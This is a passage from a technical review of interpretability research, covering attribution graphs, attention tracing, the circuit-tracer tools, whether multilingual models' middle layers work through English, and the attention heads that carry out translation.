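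Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed this in July 2025. Before softmax turns them into proportions, a head's attention scores depend on the residual stream at two positions: the query position, which receives information, and the key position, which may supply it. Leaving aside details such as word order, the score is

s = x(q)ᵀ · W_QK · x(k),

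where x(q) and x(k) are the two vectors and W_QK is a matrix of weights belonging to the head. Writing each vector as a sum of features splits the score into one term for each pair of features, plus terms for the errors and for constant biases. With 100 active features at each position, there are 10,000 pairs, which the researchers sort by size. They also calculate how much each head contributed to each link in the graph.

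In the French prompt, a limited set of heads carried the link from "small" to "large". Features for "opposite" at the query position and for adjectives at the key position helped determine where these heads attended. When the researchers suppressed the "opposite" features in the attention-score calculation, the model became much less likely to give the French for "large" and began to predict synonyms of "petit", such as "peu" and "faible". Suppressing the adjective features had a similar but weaker effect. The experiment supports the suspected role of attention and explains when the heads act, but the attention scores don't show how the heads' other weights turn smallness into largeness.

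In the multiple-choice case, the heads attended to an option partly because of features that mark a correct answer. Moving those features to a wrong option changed Haiku's choice. But the researchers could not work out how the model had recognised 1945 as the year the Second World War ended, because error terms obscured the relevant inputs.

Between two distant layers, information can take an enormous number of routes through successive heads. To avoid following them all, Kamath and colleagues built their extension with sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, so that each link spans only one layer. Without transcoders to replace the neurons, the links through neuron layers are no longer exact sums. They may also be harder to interpret or hold only for the prompt being studied. The method also doesn't automatically identify why a head ignored other positions, even though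 positions compete for its attention.

Others have tried to make attention easier to trace. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that makes a model attend to fewer positions. In GPT-2, this training reduced the number of query–key pairs needed to account for 90% of the attribution by a factor of 16.1, and the number of heads by a factor of 3.4. Computing a graph took minutes instead of hours. But the graphs explain the retrained model, which may not work the same way as the original. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) leave the model unchanged and divide the space in which queries and keys interact into a few interpretable parts.

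### How often the method works

The best test of the substitute is to run it without error terms or fixed attention. Ameisen and colleagues ran this test on an 18-layer research model, using a transcoder with 10 million features. The substitute's most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of prompts. They restricted the test to tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest cases. The 50% figure doesn't apply to Haiku. For Haiku, they report the transcoder's normalised reconstruction error, which averaged 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the research model.

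Error terms restore the exact output, but no one can interpret them. The research model completes the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone", and researchers could trace 61% of the influence on that output back through features to the prompt. The remaining 39% started at error terms. With single-layer transcoders, they could trace only 37%. Error terms are a bigger problem with unusual text. When Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled capitals and misspellings, for malicious software, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, and the researchers could not find out what had triggered the refusal.

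Features can also reproduce a layer's output by a different mechanism from the one the model uses. To check for this, Ameisen and colleagues removed features one at a time on 20 prompts and compared the effects on later features with the graphs' predictions. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graphs were a fairly good guide to which features affected which. They also made the same change to the original model and the local replacement model. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The discrepancies grew considerably in later layers. A long chain of steps in a graph is therefore less reliable than a short one, unless an experiment has tested the whole chain.

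Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe their published cases as a biased sample of successes and say that even these capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. Someone who picks an arbitrary reply should therefore expect the method to fail more often than it succeeds, though this doesn't undermine the experiments on "small".

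A person also has to interpret each graph. Lindsey and colleagues say that an experienced researcher can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually has the overall picture within one to two hours, not counting follow-up experiments. Anthropic's summary puts the time at a few hours for prompts of only tens of words. Each graph explains a single token, so a 200-token reply would take 200 to 400 hours at one to two hours per graph, unless the analysis of one token could be reused for the next.

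Even a good attribution graph describes only one case. In a joint report on replications, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and other researchers from five organisations compare attribution graphs to execution traces, which record what a program did on one particular input. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general. To learn that, researchers have to compare many prompts, as Lindsey and colleagues did on a small scale with their three languages.

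### Graphs for open models

Outside researchers can't repeat the Haiku experiments, because Anthropic has not released the model's weights. They can apply the method to open models with circuit-tracer, a free software library that participants in an Anthropic fellowship programme developed. It computes and prunes a graph, displays it so users can label and group features, and lets them change features to test their interpretation. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, lets users do some of this without programming. According to the joint report, users had generated more than 7,000 graphs there.

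The library needs a set of transcoders for the model, and training them can take a lot of computing time. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder on one H100, a high-end AI chip, takes about 210 hours for a model with 2 billion parameters and 3,844 hours for one with 9 billion. Hanna and colleagues therefore supply ready-made sets. Their 2025 paper covers models with up to 14 billion parameters, and the PyPI page for a later version of *circuit-tracer* also lists GPT-OSS with 20 billion and Gemma-3 with up to 27 billion. The largest Gemma and Qwen models on that page have only single-layer transcoders. According to Neuronpedia, the library can now work with any model in Hugging Face's Transformers collection if users write a simple mapping, but they would still need transcoders for it.

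Hanna and colleagues used the library to repeat one of the multilingual findings on Gemma-2 2B. They gave the model "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al", Spanish for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays", and found separate groups of features for basketball and for Spanish. The model normally continued with "baloncesto en la NBA". When they set the Spanish features to minus two times their original values throughout the text, it continued with "basket for the Boston Celtics". This is one sampled continuation from a small model, but it fits the division between meaning and language in Haiku.

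Hanna and colleagues left tracing attention patterns for future versions. Neuronpedia now offers a different kind of graph for one small model, Qwen3-1.7B, with nodes for attention as well as transcoder features. When a user selects an attention node, the site lists the pairs of query and key features that contributed most to where it attends.

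## Representations shared between languages

When Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the opposite of "small" in three languages, many of the same features were active each time, but the features for largeness often promoted English words most strongly. Researchers had by then been arguing for a year about whether the middle layers of a multilingual model hold English, concepts that belong to no language, or shared concepts biased toward English.

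### Three views of the middle layers

On the English-pivot view, a model translating the French word "fleur" into the Chinese "花" first converts "fleur" into an internal equivalent of "flower", then converts that into Chinese in its late layers. If so, a readout of the middle layers should show English words, including grammatical ones such as "the" and "of", whatever the languages of the prompt. Interventions should also work best with activations taken from English text, since the middle layers would already be using English-like representations.

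On the language-neutral view, "fleur", "flower" and "花" all lead to the same internal state, which is no closer to one language than to another. If this is right, a readout of that state might show words from several languages or nothing recognisable, but it should not consistently favour English. A researcher should also be able to move the concept from a run in any language into a run in any other equally well.

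On the biased-hub view, languages share internal states that lie closer to the dominant training language, which for most models is English. If so, readouts of these states should contain a lot of English in models trained mostly on English, and less in models trained on a more balanced mix of languages. Concepts should transfer between languages, though those taken from English may transfer somewhat better.

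A hub with a strong enough bias is hard to tell from an English pivot. The clearest way to distinguish them is to train a model without English and see whether its languages still share anything. An alternative to all three views is separate processing, in which each language has its own components and activations from one language are useless in another.

### English words inside Llama 2

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) applied the logit lens to Llama 2, a family of open models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. English made up 89.7% of the training text and Chinese only 0.13%, though that was still 2.6 billion tokens. Each translation prompt listed four French, German or Russian words with their Chinese translations, followed by a fifth word to translate. The researchers chose Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English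 equivalents, so they could directly compare the probabilities of the Chinese and English words at every layer.

In the first half of the network, neither word had any noticeable probability. Around the middle, the probability of the English word rose sharply and then declined, and that of the Chinese word overtook it and rose steeply in the last five layers. This pattern appeared in all three model sizes and also in a fill-in-the-blank task. English even tended to come first when the model only had to repeat a French, German or Russian word, though not when it had to repeat a Chinese one.

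Wendler and colleagues proposed that the model works with concepts that are biased towards English, although these readings look like an English pivot. This made them early supporters of the biased-hub view. They rejected the pivot explanation after measuring how closely the residual stream lined up with the vocabulary's output vectors. In the largest model, the alignment was only about 20% of that for a typical token's vector throughout the layers where English dominated, and it rose to 30% in the last ten layers, as Chinese took over. Most of the middle-layer vector therefore pointed in directions that hardly affect the logit lens.

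### Why an English word need not mean English thinking

The logit lens always answers with a token, and the vocabulary has no token for the bare concept of a flower. An invented example shows how English can come out on top without any translation. Suppose that two numbers describe the residual stream, one for the concept of a flower and one for Chinese as the output language. The unembedding matrix scores the two words as

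"flower" = 1.0 × concept

"花" = 0.7 × concept + 1.0 × Chinese.

Suppose that at a middle layer the concept number is 4 and the Chinese number is 0. "Flower" then scores 4 and "花" scores 2.8, so the lens gives "flower" 77% if these are the only two words. Later layers add 3 to the Chinese number, which raises the score for "花" to 5.8 and its share to 86%. The concept hasn't changed, and the model has not turned an English word into a Chinese one. "Flower" led at the middle layer because its output vector was closer to the concept, as one might expect after training on text that is 90% English.

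Some lenses also pick up a language from the text they are fitted on. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, fitted one lens on English text and another on Chinese text, then applied both to the same internal states of the open model Ministral-3-8B. At one layer, the two lenses disagreed about the top token on every prompt, whereas two lenses fitted on the same language disagreed on at most 10% of prompts. The researchers also split the scores into features shared by many vocabulary tokens. At one layer, the same feature contributed most to both lenses' top tokens on up to 78% of prompts, so the top tokens often had similar content in different languages.

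The plain logit lens that Wendler and colleagues used needs no fitting, but it has its own bias. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) compared several methods on the same internal states, using up to 12 models and 27 languages. The plain lens gave the most probability to English. The tuned lens favoured the languages of the task, but it is trained to imitate the final layer, where the model is about to write in the target language, which is why Wendler and colleagues had avoided it. Another method did not use the vocabulary and instead compared each state with the typical activations for each language. It also showed less English than the plain lens did.

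Some of the English, however, comes from the model rather than the method used to measure it. Bayazit and colleagues applied the same method to three models when neither the source nor the target language was English. They found more probability on English words in Llama-2-7B than in Aya-23-8B and Apertus-8B, which have stronger multilingual abilities. The biased-hub view predicts this kind of difference.

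Patching can provide a check that doesn't depend on the vocabulary. In *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), results from the lens and patching agree on when a model's choice of language becomes fixed. For translation from English into Nynorsk, a written form of Norwegian, the probability of English function words rose from 1% at layer 16 to 47% at layer 22, then fell to 3% by layer 33. For translation into Russian, Cyrillic script stayed at 10% or less until layer 24. The paper describes the middle layers as defaulting to English and other well-resourced languages in the Latin alphabet. English was the source language in these examples, so some of the English may have come from the prompt.

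### Moving a concept from one language to another

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, used patching to test whether Llama 2 7B handles a concept separately from its language. They gave the model one prompt to translate the German word for "book" into Italian and another to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. They then copied the residual stream at the last token of the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time. When they copied any of the first dozen or so layers, the model still wrote "lemon" in Chinese. From about layer 12 it wrote "lemon" in Italian, and from about layer 16 it wrote "book" in Italian. Between those two points, the last position already held the output language but not yet the word's meaning.

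Dumas and colleagues considered two possible explanations. The model might extract a language-independent concept and then express it in the output language, which requires one set of components for each output language. Or the concept might stay tied to its input language, in which case the model needs a separate mapping for each pair of input and output languages. For 23 languages, the first explanation requires 23 sets of components and the second requires 506 mappings.

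To decide between them, the researchers took "book" from five prompts with different input languages, averaged the residual streams at the end of the word, and put the average in place of "lemon" in the French-to-Chinese prompt. If each vector is the sum of a concept part c and a language part l, the average over k languages is

(1/k) · Σ (c + l) = c + (1/k) · Σ l.

Averaging a word's representations across languages preserves the concept and blurs the languages together. The model translated the average for "book" into Chinese with a higher probability than when "book" came from a single language. Averaging over different prompts with the same language pair did not produce this gain. If concept and language were inseparable, the average across languages should be too muddled for any mapping between a particular pair to handle. The result held in five more models, including Llama 2 70B.

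This is good evidence against a separate mapping for each pair of languages. It is weaker evidence against the English pivot, because averaging would also be harmless if the model had already converted all five words into the same English form. The words were also easy to translate. Dumas and colleagues did not try concepts with no ready equivalent in other languages, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods.

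The strongest evidence that models work through English comes from Schut, Gal and Farquhar's *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025). They had four large open models write 720 sentences each and used the logit lens to check whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the intermediate layers. For Mandarin, it appeared for 41% of words in Aya-23-35B and 71% in Gemma-2-27B. Nouns and verbs often passed through English, but in Aya and Llama-3.1-70B, articles and prepositions seldom did. A model that composed an English sentence and then translated it should need articles and prepositions too, so the result fits poorly with a literal version of the pivot view.

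Schut and colleagues also built steering vectors for topics such as animals from sentences in five languages, and added them while the models wrote. Vectors from English generally worked best, even when the model was writing in another language. This counts against a shared space that is strictly neutral between languages. But a model trained mostly on English may represent a topic more cleanly when the text is in English, and the vectors for one topic were fairly similar across languages. Schut and colleagues conclude that models operate in a space centred on English, which is compatible with a shared hub biased towards English.

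### Grammatical features in 23 languages

"Book" and "lemon" mean much the same in every language, but languages mark plurals, tense and gender differently. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for features that represent these categories in two open models. More than 90% of Llama-3-8B's training text was English, while the developers of Aya-23-8B designed it for 23 languages. The study covered those 23 languages and examined each model's middle layer.

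For each category in each language, the researchers trained a probe on annotated sentences, for instance to detect plurals in Turkish. They also trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer. They then used a refined form of attribution patching to rank the autoencoder's features by their effect on each probe, and compared the top 32 across languages. The overlap, calculated in the same way as for Haiku's translated paragraphs, reached 50%, at which two lists of 32 share about 21 features. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that have grammatical gender. For most categories, the overlap was similar in Llama and Aya, so balanced training seems to have made little difference to it.

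Next, they removed every feature that was on the list for at least two languages. The average performance of the Llama probes fell to 61%, close to chance. When they removed only the most widely shared quarter of these features, it fell to 64%. The probes therefore relied mostly on a small set of highly multilingual features. But probes can rely on features that the model itself hardly uses, as the experiment on deceptive answers in Gemma showed.

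For this reason, the researchers also changed features while the model was translating between English, French, German and Turkish. Setting a single feature to a multiple of its normal maximum often turned a present-tense translation into the past tense, or a singular into a plural, and rarely disturbed other grammatical categories. For some categories, however, one feature was often not enough, and extreme settings could produce nonsense. Brinkmann and colleagues noticed that some features with a large effect on a probe had no comparable effect on the text.

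The researchers trained their autoencoder mainly on English text. They checked that it also reconstructed activations from other languages well, but it may still have learned few features for distinctions that English lacks, which would make the overlap between languages look larger than it is.

### Training models without English

Studies of finished models can't show whether English caused the sharing. To test this, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained four models, each with 12 layers and about 178 million parameters, on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese text. English made up 20% to 90% of the text, depending on the model. They trained a fifth model on equal amounts of the other four languages and no English.

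The researchers trained cross-layer transcoders for these models and scored each feature by how evenly its activity was spread over the five languages:

H = −Σ p(l) · ln p(l) / ln 5,

where p(l) is the proportion of the feature's active passages that are in language l. A feature that is active in only one language scores 0. One split evenly between two languages scores 0.43, and one spread evenly over all five scores 1.

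In every mixture, the average score was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again towards the end. The model without English followed the same curve, peaking at layers 5 and 6. This is hard to reconcile with the English-pivot view. Another language could have served as the pivot, but the four languages had equal shares, so none is an obvious candidate.

English still had some influence when the training text included it. As its share of that text grew, the overlap between its features and those of the other languages rose from 77% to 84%. The other languages' features overlapped more with one another, at 89%. Harrasse and colleagues describe English as a point of convergence, and conclude that shared representations don't need a dominant language, although one can pull them towards itself. This is essentially the biased-hub view, and these experiments are its most direct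 support.

The score records only where a feature is active, so a feature for full stops or digits would probably score high without representing any shared meaning. But the researchers also traced individual answers with attribution graphs, and again found multilingual groups of features in the middle layers, mostly for content words. Articles and similar words were processed in a more language-specific way, as in Schut and colleagues' readings. The models were also tiny by current standards. Versions with only four layers did not show the rise and fall, but the ready-made Llama-3.2-1B did, so depth seems to matter. Nobody has repeated the experiment without English on a model close to the size of a commercial one.

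Despite the shared representations, even the model with balanced training did better in English. Harrasse and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the tokenizer, which cut Arabic words into small fragments that the first few layers had to reassemble.

### Where languages go separate ways

None of these views requires the whole network to be shared. *The Same But Different* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compared English and Chinese on one task where the two languages work alike and another where they differ.

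In the first task, one sentence introduces two people, Susan and Mary, and the next breaks off before naming the person Susan gives a drink to. The model has to supply the missing name, "Mary". Earlier work on GPT-2 had found that some attention heads detect the repeated name, others steer attention away from it, and a third group copies the remaining name. The multilingual model BLOOM-560M used largely the same heads for these steps in English and Chinese. The correlation between how often each head was active in the English and Chinese versions was 0.72, compared with 0.48 between the English version and an unrelated English task.

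Two models, one trained only on English and the other only on Chinese, also developed very similar circuits. They had only their architecture in common, so they can't have shared any representations. A similar procedure in two languages is therefore weak evidence of shared representations unless the same components carry it out in both, as they did in BLOOM.

The second task was to continue sentences like "Now I walk. Yesterday I also", where English needs "walked" but Chinese repeats the verb unchanged. In Qwen2-0.5B, the heads that copied the verb mattered in both languages. Two other heads, which favoured past-tense words, were often active in English but not in Chinese. When Zhang, Yu and colleagues removed the contribution of the neurons in the last few layers, the model ranked the right verb first in 18% of English cases, down from 58%. In Chinese the figure fell only from 25% to 24%,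 although the model was already poor at the Chinese task. The model seems to use a shared procedure for both languages, with additional components for the English past tense.

Mathematics ought to favour shared representations, since the sums are the same in every language. In *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, Bogdanov and Huang (2026) tested five open models with up to 4 billion parameters on 250 school problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. For each model, they kept only the problems it solved in all six languages, which left between 60 and 202. They trained sparse autoencoders on each model, allowing 128 active features at a time, and counted how many features were active in both languages of a pair.

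| Model | Active features shared between two languages |
|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 87–96% |
| Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B | 11–15% in the earliest layers studied, 50–62% in the last |
| Phi-3-mini | 1–17% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4–6% |

They then tested whether the shared features were interchangeable. During a German solution, for example, they replaced the values of the shared features with those from the French solution to the same problem, left everything else unchanged, and checked the model's next token at the end of the reasoning. In one layer of Gemma, where about 96% of the features were shared, the swap changed the most likely token in 63% of cases. The Llama swaps changed it less often, but each involved only about six features, against more than 110 in Gemma. Measured by disruption per feature swapped, Gemma did no better than Llama.

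However, the shared features evidently carried some information about the particular problem, even if their values could not simply be swapped between languages. In 12 of 14 comparisons, values from the same problem in another language did less damage than values from a different problem.

Bogdanov and Huang also trained a second autoencoder, rewarding it for similar feature activity when the same problem appeared in different languages. This made the languages look more alike in nearly every layer of every model. It made swaps less disruptive in all 25 Qwen layers they tested, but in none of the 16 Gemma layers. High similarity between two languages therefore doesn't reliably show that a swap between them will cause little disruption.

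Bogdanov and Huang's figure for Llama is lower than the overlap of up to 50% that Brinkmann and colleagues found in a larger Llama model, but the two studies measured different things. Brinkmann and colleagues compared the features that mattered most for one grammatical category over a whole sentence. Bogdanov and Huang compared all the features active at a single position, and matched positions by counting back from the end of the reasoning. French and Chinese solutions may have been at different steps at the same count, which would lower the overlap. The most consistently shared features tended to mark that the answer was near, rather than the arithmetic in the middle of the reasoning.

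*LLM Parameters for Math Across Languages* (2026) examines weights instead of activations and finds that languages partly share the parameters that matter for mathematics. The sharing is greatest in the intermediate layers, and later layers are more specialised by language. This agrees with the curve in Harrasse and colleagues' small models, but not with Qwen3, where the overlap kept growing towards the final layers. Because models vary so much, a researcher who has worked out how one model solves a problem in English can't assume that it solves the problem the same way in Russian, even if most of the active features are the same.

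## The attention heads that carry out translation

Since only attention heads move information between positions, some of them must link a source sentence to its translation. Most earlier searches for these heads used single words, but two studies from 2026 used whole sentences. Lasnier and colleagues changed the example translations in the prompt, while Brinton and colleagues changed the sentence to be translated, so the two studies probably found heads with different functions.

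### Choosing the language and keeping the meaning

Lasnier and colleagues divided translation into two subtasks: writing in the target language and preserving the meaning of the source. They studied base models from the Gemma-3, Qwen3 and Llama families, with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The models translated in both directions between English and ten other languages: Arabic, Chinese, French, Hindi, Japanese, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish, Swahili and Wolof.

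The prompts contained no instructions, so the model had to infer from the five example translations that it should translate, and into which language. Mixing the languages of the examples hid the target language, and using unrelated sentences hid that the task was translation. The sentence to translate stayed the same throughout.

When the researchers patched the heads one at a time, only 5 to 10 stood out, about 1% of the total, and these were much the same in every translation direction. Lasnier and colleagues call the heads that restored the target language "language heads" and those that restored the meaning "translation heads". In Gemma-3-12B, they compared the top 5% of heads for each subtask and found an overlap of 0.13, on the same measure used for features in different languages. Two lists of 50 heads with that overlap would share 11 or 12, compared with 2 or 3 if the lists were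 drawn at random from a thousand heads. The two groups are therefore mostly separate but overlap more than chance would predict.

The pattern was clearest where the model could translate well. Qwen3 models write Swahili poorly, and hardly any of their heads stood out for that language.

The researchers patched in each translation head's average activation over many prompts, which all ended in different sentences. This average can restore only what the prompts had in common, such as the fact that the answer should be a translation. It can't supply the information that the particular sentence being translated is about a cat. The experiment therefore doesn't show that these heads carry the meaning of the sentence, although the name "translation head" suggests that they do.

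Two other results fit this reading. Averages from the translation heads worked almost as well in other translation directions as in the one they came from, except when Wolof was involved. The researchers also multiplied the averages by the unembedding matrix to see which tokens they promoted. In Gemma-3-4B, the top language head for English to French promoted "French", "Quebec" and "France". The top translation head promoted unrelated fragments in several scripts, along with "Pokémon".

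In *Finding the Translation Switch*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar signal among the features of Gemma-2-2B. They used only 98 English sentences and their Chinese translations to narrow about a thousand candidates down to 45 features that seem to start the model translating. The unmodified model failed to translate faithfully into Chinese 19% of the time, for instance by answering in the wrong language or repeating the source. Amplifying one of the features cut this to 10%. It also cut the failure rate for Arabic from 42% to 29%, although the researchers had found the feature using Chinese. The approach also worked on a larger Gemma model but not on Llama.

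### Adding and removing the heads' signals

If the heads carry the two signals, adding those signals to a prompt without examples should make the model translate. Lasnier and colleagues gave Gemma-3-12B a sentence with no examples or instruction, and added the average outputs of 1% of the heads of each kind. The model then translated about as well as it did with a written instruction. It averaged 34.9 BLEU when translating out of English. With five examples in the prompt, it averaged 37.51, but that figure covers all 20 directions, including the easier ones into English.

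Adding only one kind of signal worked much less well. With translation heads alone, the model often preserved the meaning but wrote Chinese or Spanish instead of French. With language heads alone, it wrote French but sometimes didn't translate. For example, it answered a sentence about a naval blockade with "Vrai" ("True"). The two roles aren't completely separate, since in three of the five samples in the paper, the language heads alone produced a good translation. Perhaps the most natural French response to an English sentence is often a translation.

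The researchers also set the heads' outputs to zero while explicitly instructing the model to translate. For translation out of English, removing 1% of the language heads made the scores collapse. Gemma started in French and then switched to English, as in "un homme appelé Aristarchus said that the Solar System moved around the Sun". When translation heads were removed, the scores declined more gradually, and the model repeated the source or left out part of the content.

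The pattern reversed when the model translated into English. It kept writing English whichever heads the researchers removed, but removing the translation heads made its translations much worse. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that the model defaults strongly to English because it was trained mostly on English text, so it needs its language heads mainly to write other languages. Removing the same number of randomly chosen heads did much less harm, so general damage to the model is unlikely to explain these results.

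The missing content suggests the translation heads may do more than signal the task. Setting a head to zero removes everything it contributes, including any information about the particular sentence that averaging would have hidden.

### Heads that carry the sentence

Brinton and colleagues kept the examples intact and replaced the source sentence, so their method finds heads that carry information about that sentence. They studied Llama-3.1-8B and Aya-23-8B in all 56 directions between English, Spanish, German, French, Turkish, Arabic, Hindi and Hebrew.

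Again, a few heads had much larger effects than the rest. In Llama, the strongest head's estimated effect was typically over 100 times that of the median head. The ten heads with the largest effects specific to translation were all in layers 13 and 14. Nine of them ranked among the top 30 in all 56 translation directions, and the tenth in 55. Each top head's effect also nearly always had the same sign across directions, either helping or hindering the correct translation. In Aya, the main heads were in layers 15 to 20.

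As a control, the researchers had the model copy a sentence in the same language. The strongest Llama head had an average effect of 1.08 on translation but only 0.14 on copying. Because a model can copy text without using its meaning, this difference alone does not show that the head is specialised for translation.

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found two separate kinds of copying heads in Llama-2-7B and other open models. Some heads copy one token at a time. Others, which the researchers call concept induction heads, copy a whole word such as "waxwing", even when the tokenizer splits it into pieces. They identified the concept induction heads by testing whether a head raised the probability of the token after next, which suggests that it had supplied more than the next token.

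Removing the token-copying heads stopped the model from repeating random tokens, and it began to paraphrase ordinary text that it should have copied exactly. Removing the concept heads left copying intact but made the model worse at translating words and at giving synonyms and antonyms. Feucht and colleagues also patched the outputs of 80 concept heads from a Spanish-to-Italian translation prompt into a Japanese-to-Chinese one. The model then gave the Chinese translation of the Spanish word. Patching a different group of heads changed the output language but kept the word's meaning. Lasnier and colleagues' language heads similarly affect the output language more than the meaning.

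Earlier studies of translation identified heads in other ways, and some of the results seem to disagree. In *Exploring Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had Llama-2-7B translate single words, and corrupted the prompt by replacing the name of the target language with "Nothing". They found that fewer than 5% of heads mattered. When Lasnier and colleagues examined the same model, four of the top five heads from that study were language heads, which makes sense because the corruption had removed the language's name. But the study's most important head, in the last layer, had almost no effect in Lasnier and colleagues' own experiment.

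In *Token Alignment Heads*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) looked for heads that map each source token to its translation. These heads, too, are few and similar across language pairs, and removing them sharply reduces translation quality. The simultaneous speech-translation system in *AlignAtt4LLM* (2026) uses eight of them per language pair in a Gemma model to help decide which words of a draft are safe to output. Lasnier and colleagues did not find Liu and colleagues' heads among their own in a small Qwen model, which they attribute to the different aims of the searches. Their averaging would also have hidden such a head, because the source word it attends to changes from sentence to sentence.

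### Translating through a common form

Brinton and colleagues tested what they call the interlingua hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a model converts the source sentence into an internal representation that is not specific to one language or task, then generates the target sentence from it. The model would largely reuse the components it needs for reading and writing each language separately, so it would not need a special mechanism for a pair such as French to Turkish. The common representation could still lean towards English, as in the biased-hub view.

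If the hypothesis is right, they argued, the quality of a translation should depend on how well the model handles each language, and not on the particular pair. They compared two formulas for predicting BLEU:

BLEU = b₀ + b₁·s + b₂·t

BLEU = b₀ + b₁·s + b₂·t + b₃·s·t

Here s and t measure the model's skill in the source and target languages, and the values of b are fitted to the data. The last term in the second formula is the interaction, which lets the benefit of skill in one language depend on skill in the other.

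The best measure of skill was accuracy on GlobalMMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on general knowledge in many languages. Across the 306 translation directions between 18 languages, the first formula with this measure explained 73.9% of the variation in BLEU for Llama and 51.0% for Aya. Adding the interaction raised Llama's figure to 74.1%, which was not a statistically significant change, and left Aya's the same. Accuracy on a grammar test explained only 29% for Llama and 24% for Aya. When the researchers instead fitted two scores for each language, one as a source and one as a target, the sum of the source language's score and the target language's score explained 93% of the variation for Llama and 88% for Aya.

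This regularity doesn't show that all translation directions share a mechanism. A model could instead have 306 separate mechanisms, one for each direction, each working better the more text the model had seen in its two languages. Translations into French would then be good whatever the source language, and translations into Hebrew would be worse, so the first formula could fit just as closely. GlobalMMLU accuracy also tends to be higher in languages with more training data, so it can't be used to tell separate mechanisms from a shared one.

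The interaction term multiplies two measures of skill, so it also wouldn't detect a shortcut that exists because two languages are similar, such as Spanish and Portuguese. Such a shortcut could account for some of the variation that the formulas leave unexplained.

A significant interaction would not have refuted the hypothesis either, because reading and writing accuracy multiply even when every sentence takes the same route. A model with a single shared route might read 90% of sentences correctly and then write 80% of those correctly, for a success rate of 72%. If it read only 45% correctly, its success rate would fall by 36 percentage points, to 36%. If the model wrote only 40% correctly, the same decline in reading would lower its success rate by 18 points, from 36% to 18%.

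Brinton and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is only correlational. They also found that the target language affected BLEU scores far more than the source language did. This could mean that writing is harder for these models than reading, but BLEU counts exact matches of word sequences, so it may give equally good translations lower scores in some target languages.

### Few heads, but several jobs

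To get causal evidence, Brinton and colleagues removed heads and tested the models on tasks in one language. For each target language, they chose the ten heads that most favoured correct translations and replaced their outputs with averages. BLEU fell for all eight languages in both models, by roughly twice as much as when they removed random heads from the same layers. Because removing random heads also lowered BLEU, part of the drop probably reflects general disruption.

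Removing the chosen heads also made the models worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones on GlobalMMLU, again by more than removing random heads did. These questions involve no translation, so the heads can't be used only for translation.

Translation may depend on a small fraction of a model's heads even if those heads mostly do other things. The concept heads that Feucht and colleagues found, for example, also help with synonyms and antonyms. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) reports heads that track several relations between words when a model uses surrounding sentences to translate. To show that a head was used only for translation, researchers would have to remove it and find no effect on a wide range of other tasks.

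The grammar results are much weaker. The researchers measured each model's preference for grammatical over ungrammatical sentences as a difference in log-probability. In Llama, this difference averaged 8.64. Removing the chosen heads reduced it by 0.092, and removing random heads reduced it by 0.069. In Aya, it averaged 7.08 and the reductions were 0.026 and 0.045, so removing random heads had the larger effect. Brinton and colleagues put more weight on the consistent direction of the effect, since removing the chosen heads weakened the preference in all eight languages. Removing random heads also weakened it in seven of the eight in each model.

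Removing the ten heads that most favoured incorrect translations had a clearer effect. It strengthened the preference for grammatical sentences by 0.179 in Llama and 0.072 in Aya, while removing random heads from the same layers slightly weakened it. This suggests some overlap between translation and grammar, but a head that made the model less certain about everything could produce the same result.

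These figures don't support the main text's claim that the most influential translation heads strongly affect grammar in a single language. They fit better with a narrower interpretation, that the heads may fetch meaning from earlier text and contribute little to making a sentence grammatical. Translation requires the model to connect a new word to a source sentence, and a multiple-choice question requires it to connect an answer to a question earlier in the text, whereas grammar often depends on a few words within the same sentence.

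That would support only part of the interlingua hypothesis, because it would show that the model reuses a step that fetches meaning, not everything it needs to write a language. The weak result doesn't refute the rest of the hypothesis, though, because Brinton and colleagues selected heads by their activity at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any of the translation, and could have missed heads that handle agreement later in the sentence. Neurons may also do much of this work. In Brinkmann and colleagues' experiments, changing features that represent tense or number did alter translations.

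### Learning to translate Xhosa without translations

If models translate through a common representation, training them on text in one language, without translations, should make them translate better. Brinton and colleagues tested this with Xhosa, a South African language the models had seen little of. They further trained Llama-3.1-8B and the smaller TinyAya-3B on 100 million tokens. In one version, 80% of the text was Xhosa and 20% was unrelated English, French and German. In the other, the text was all Xhosa sentences paired with their English translations, in both directions.

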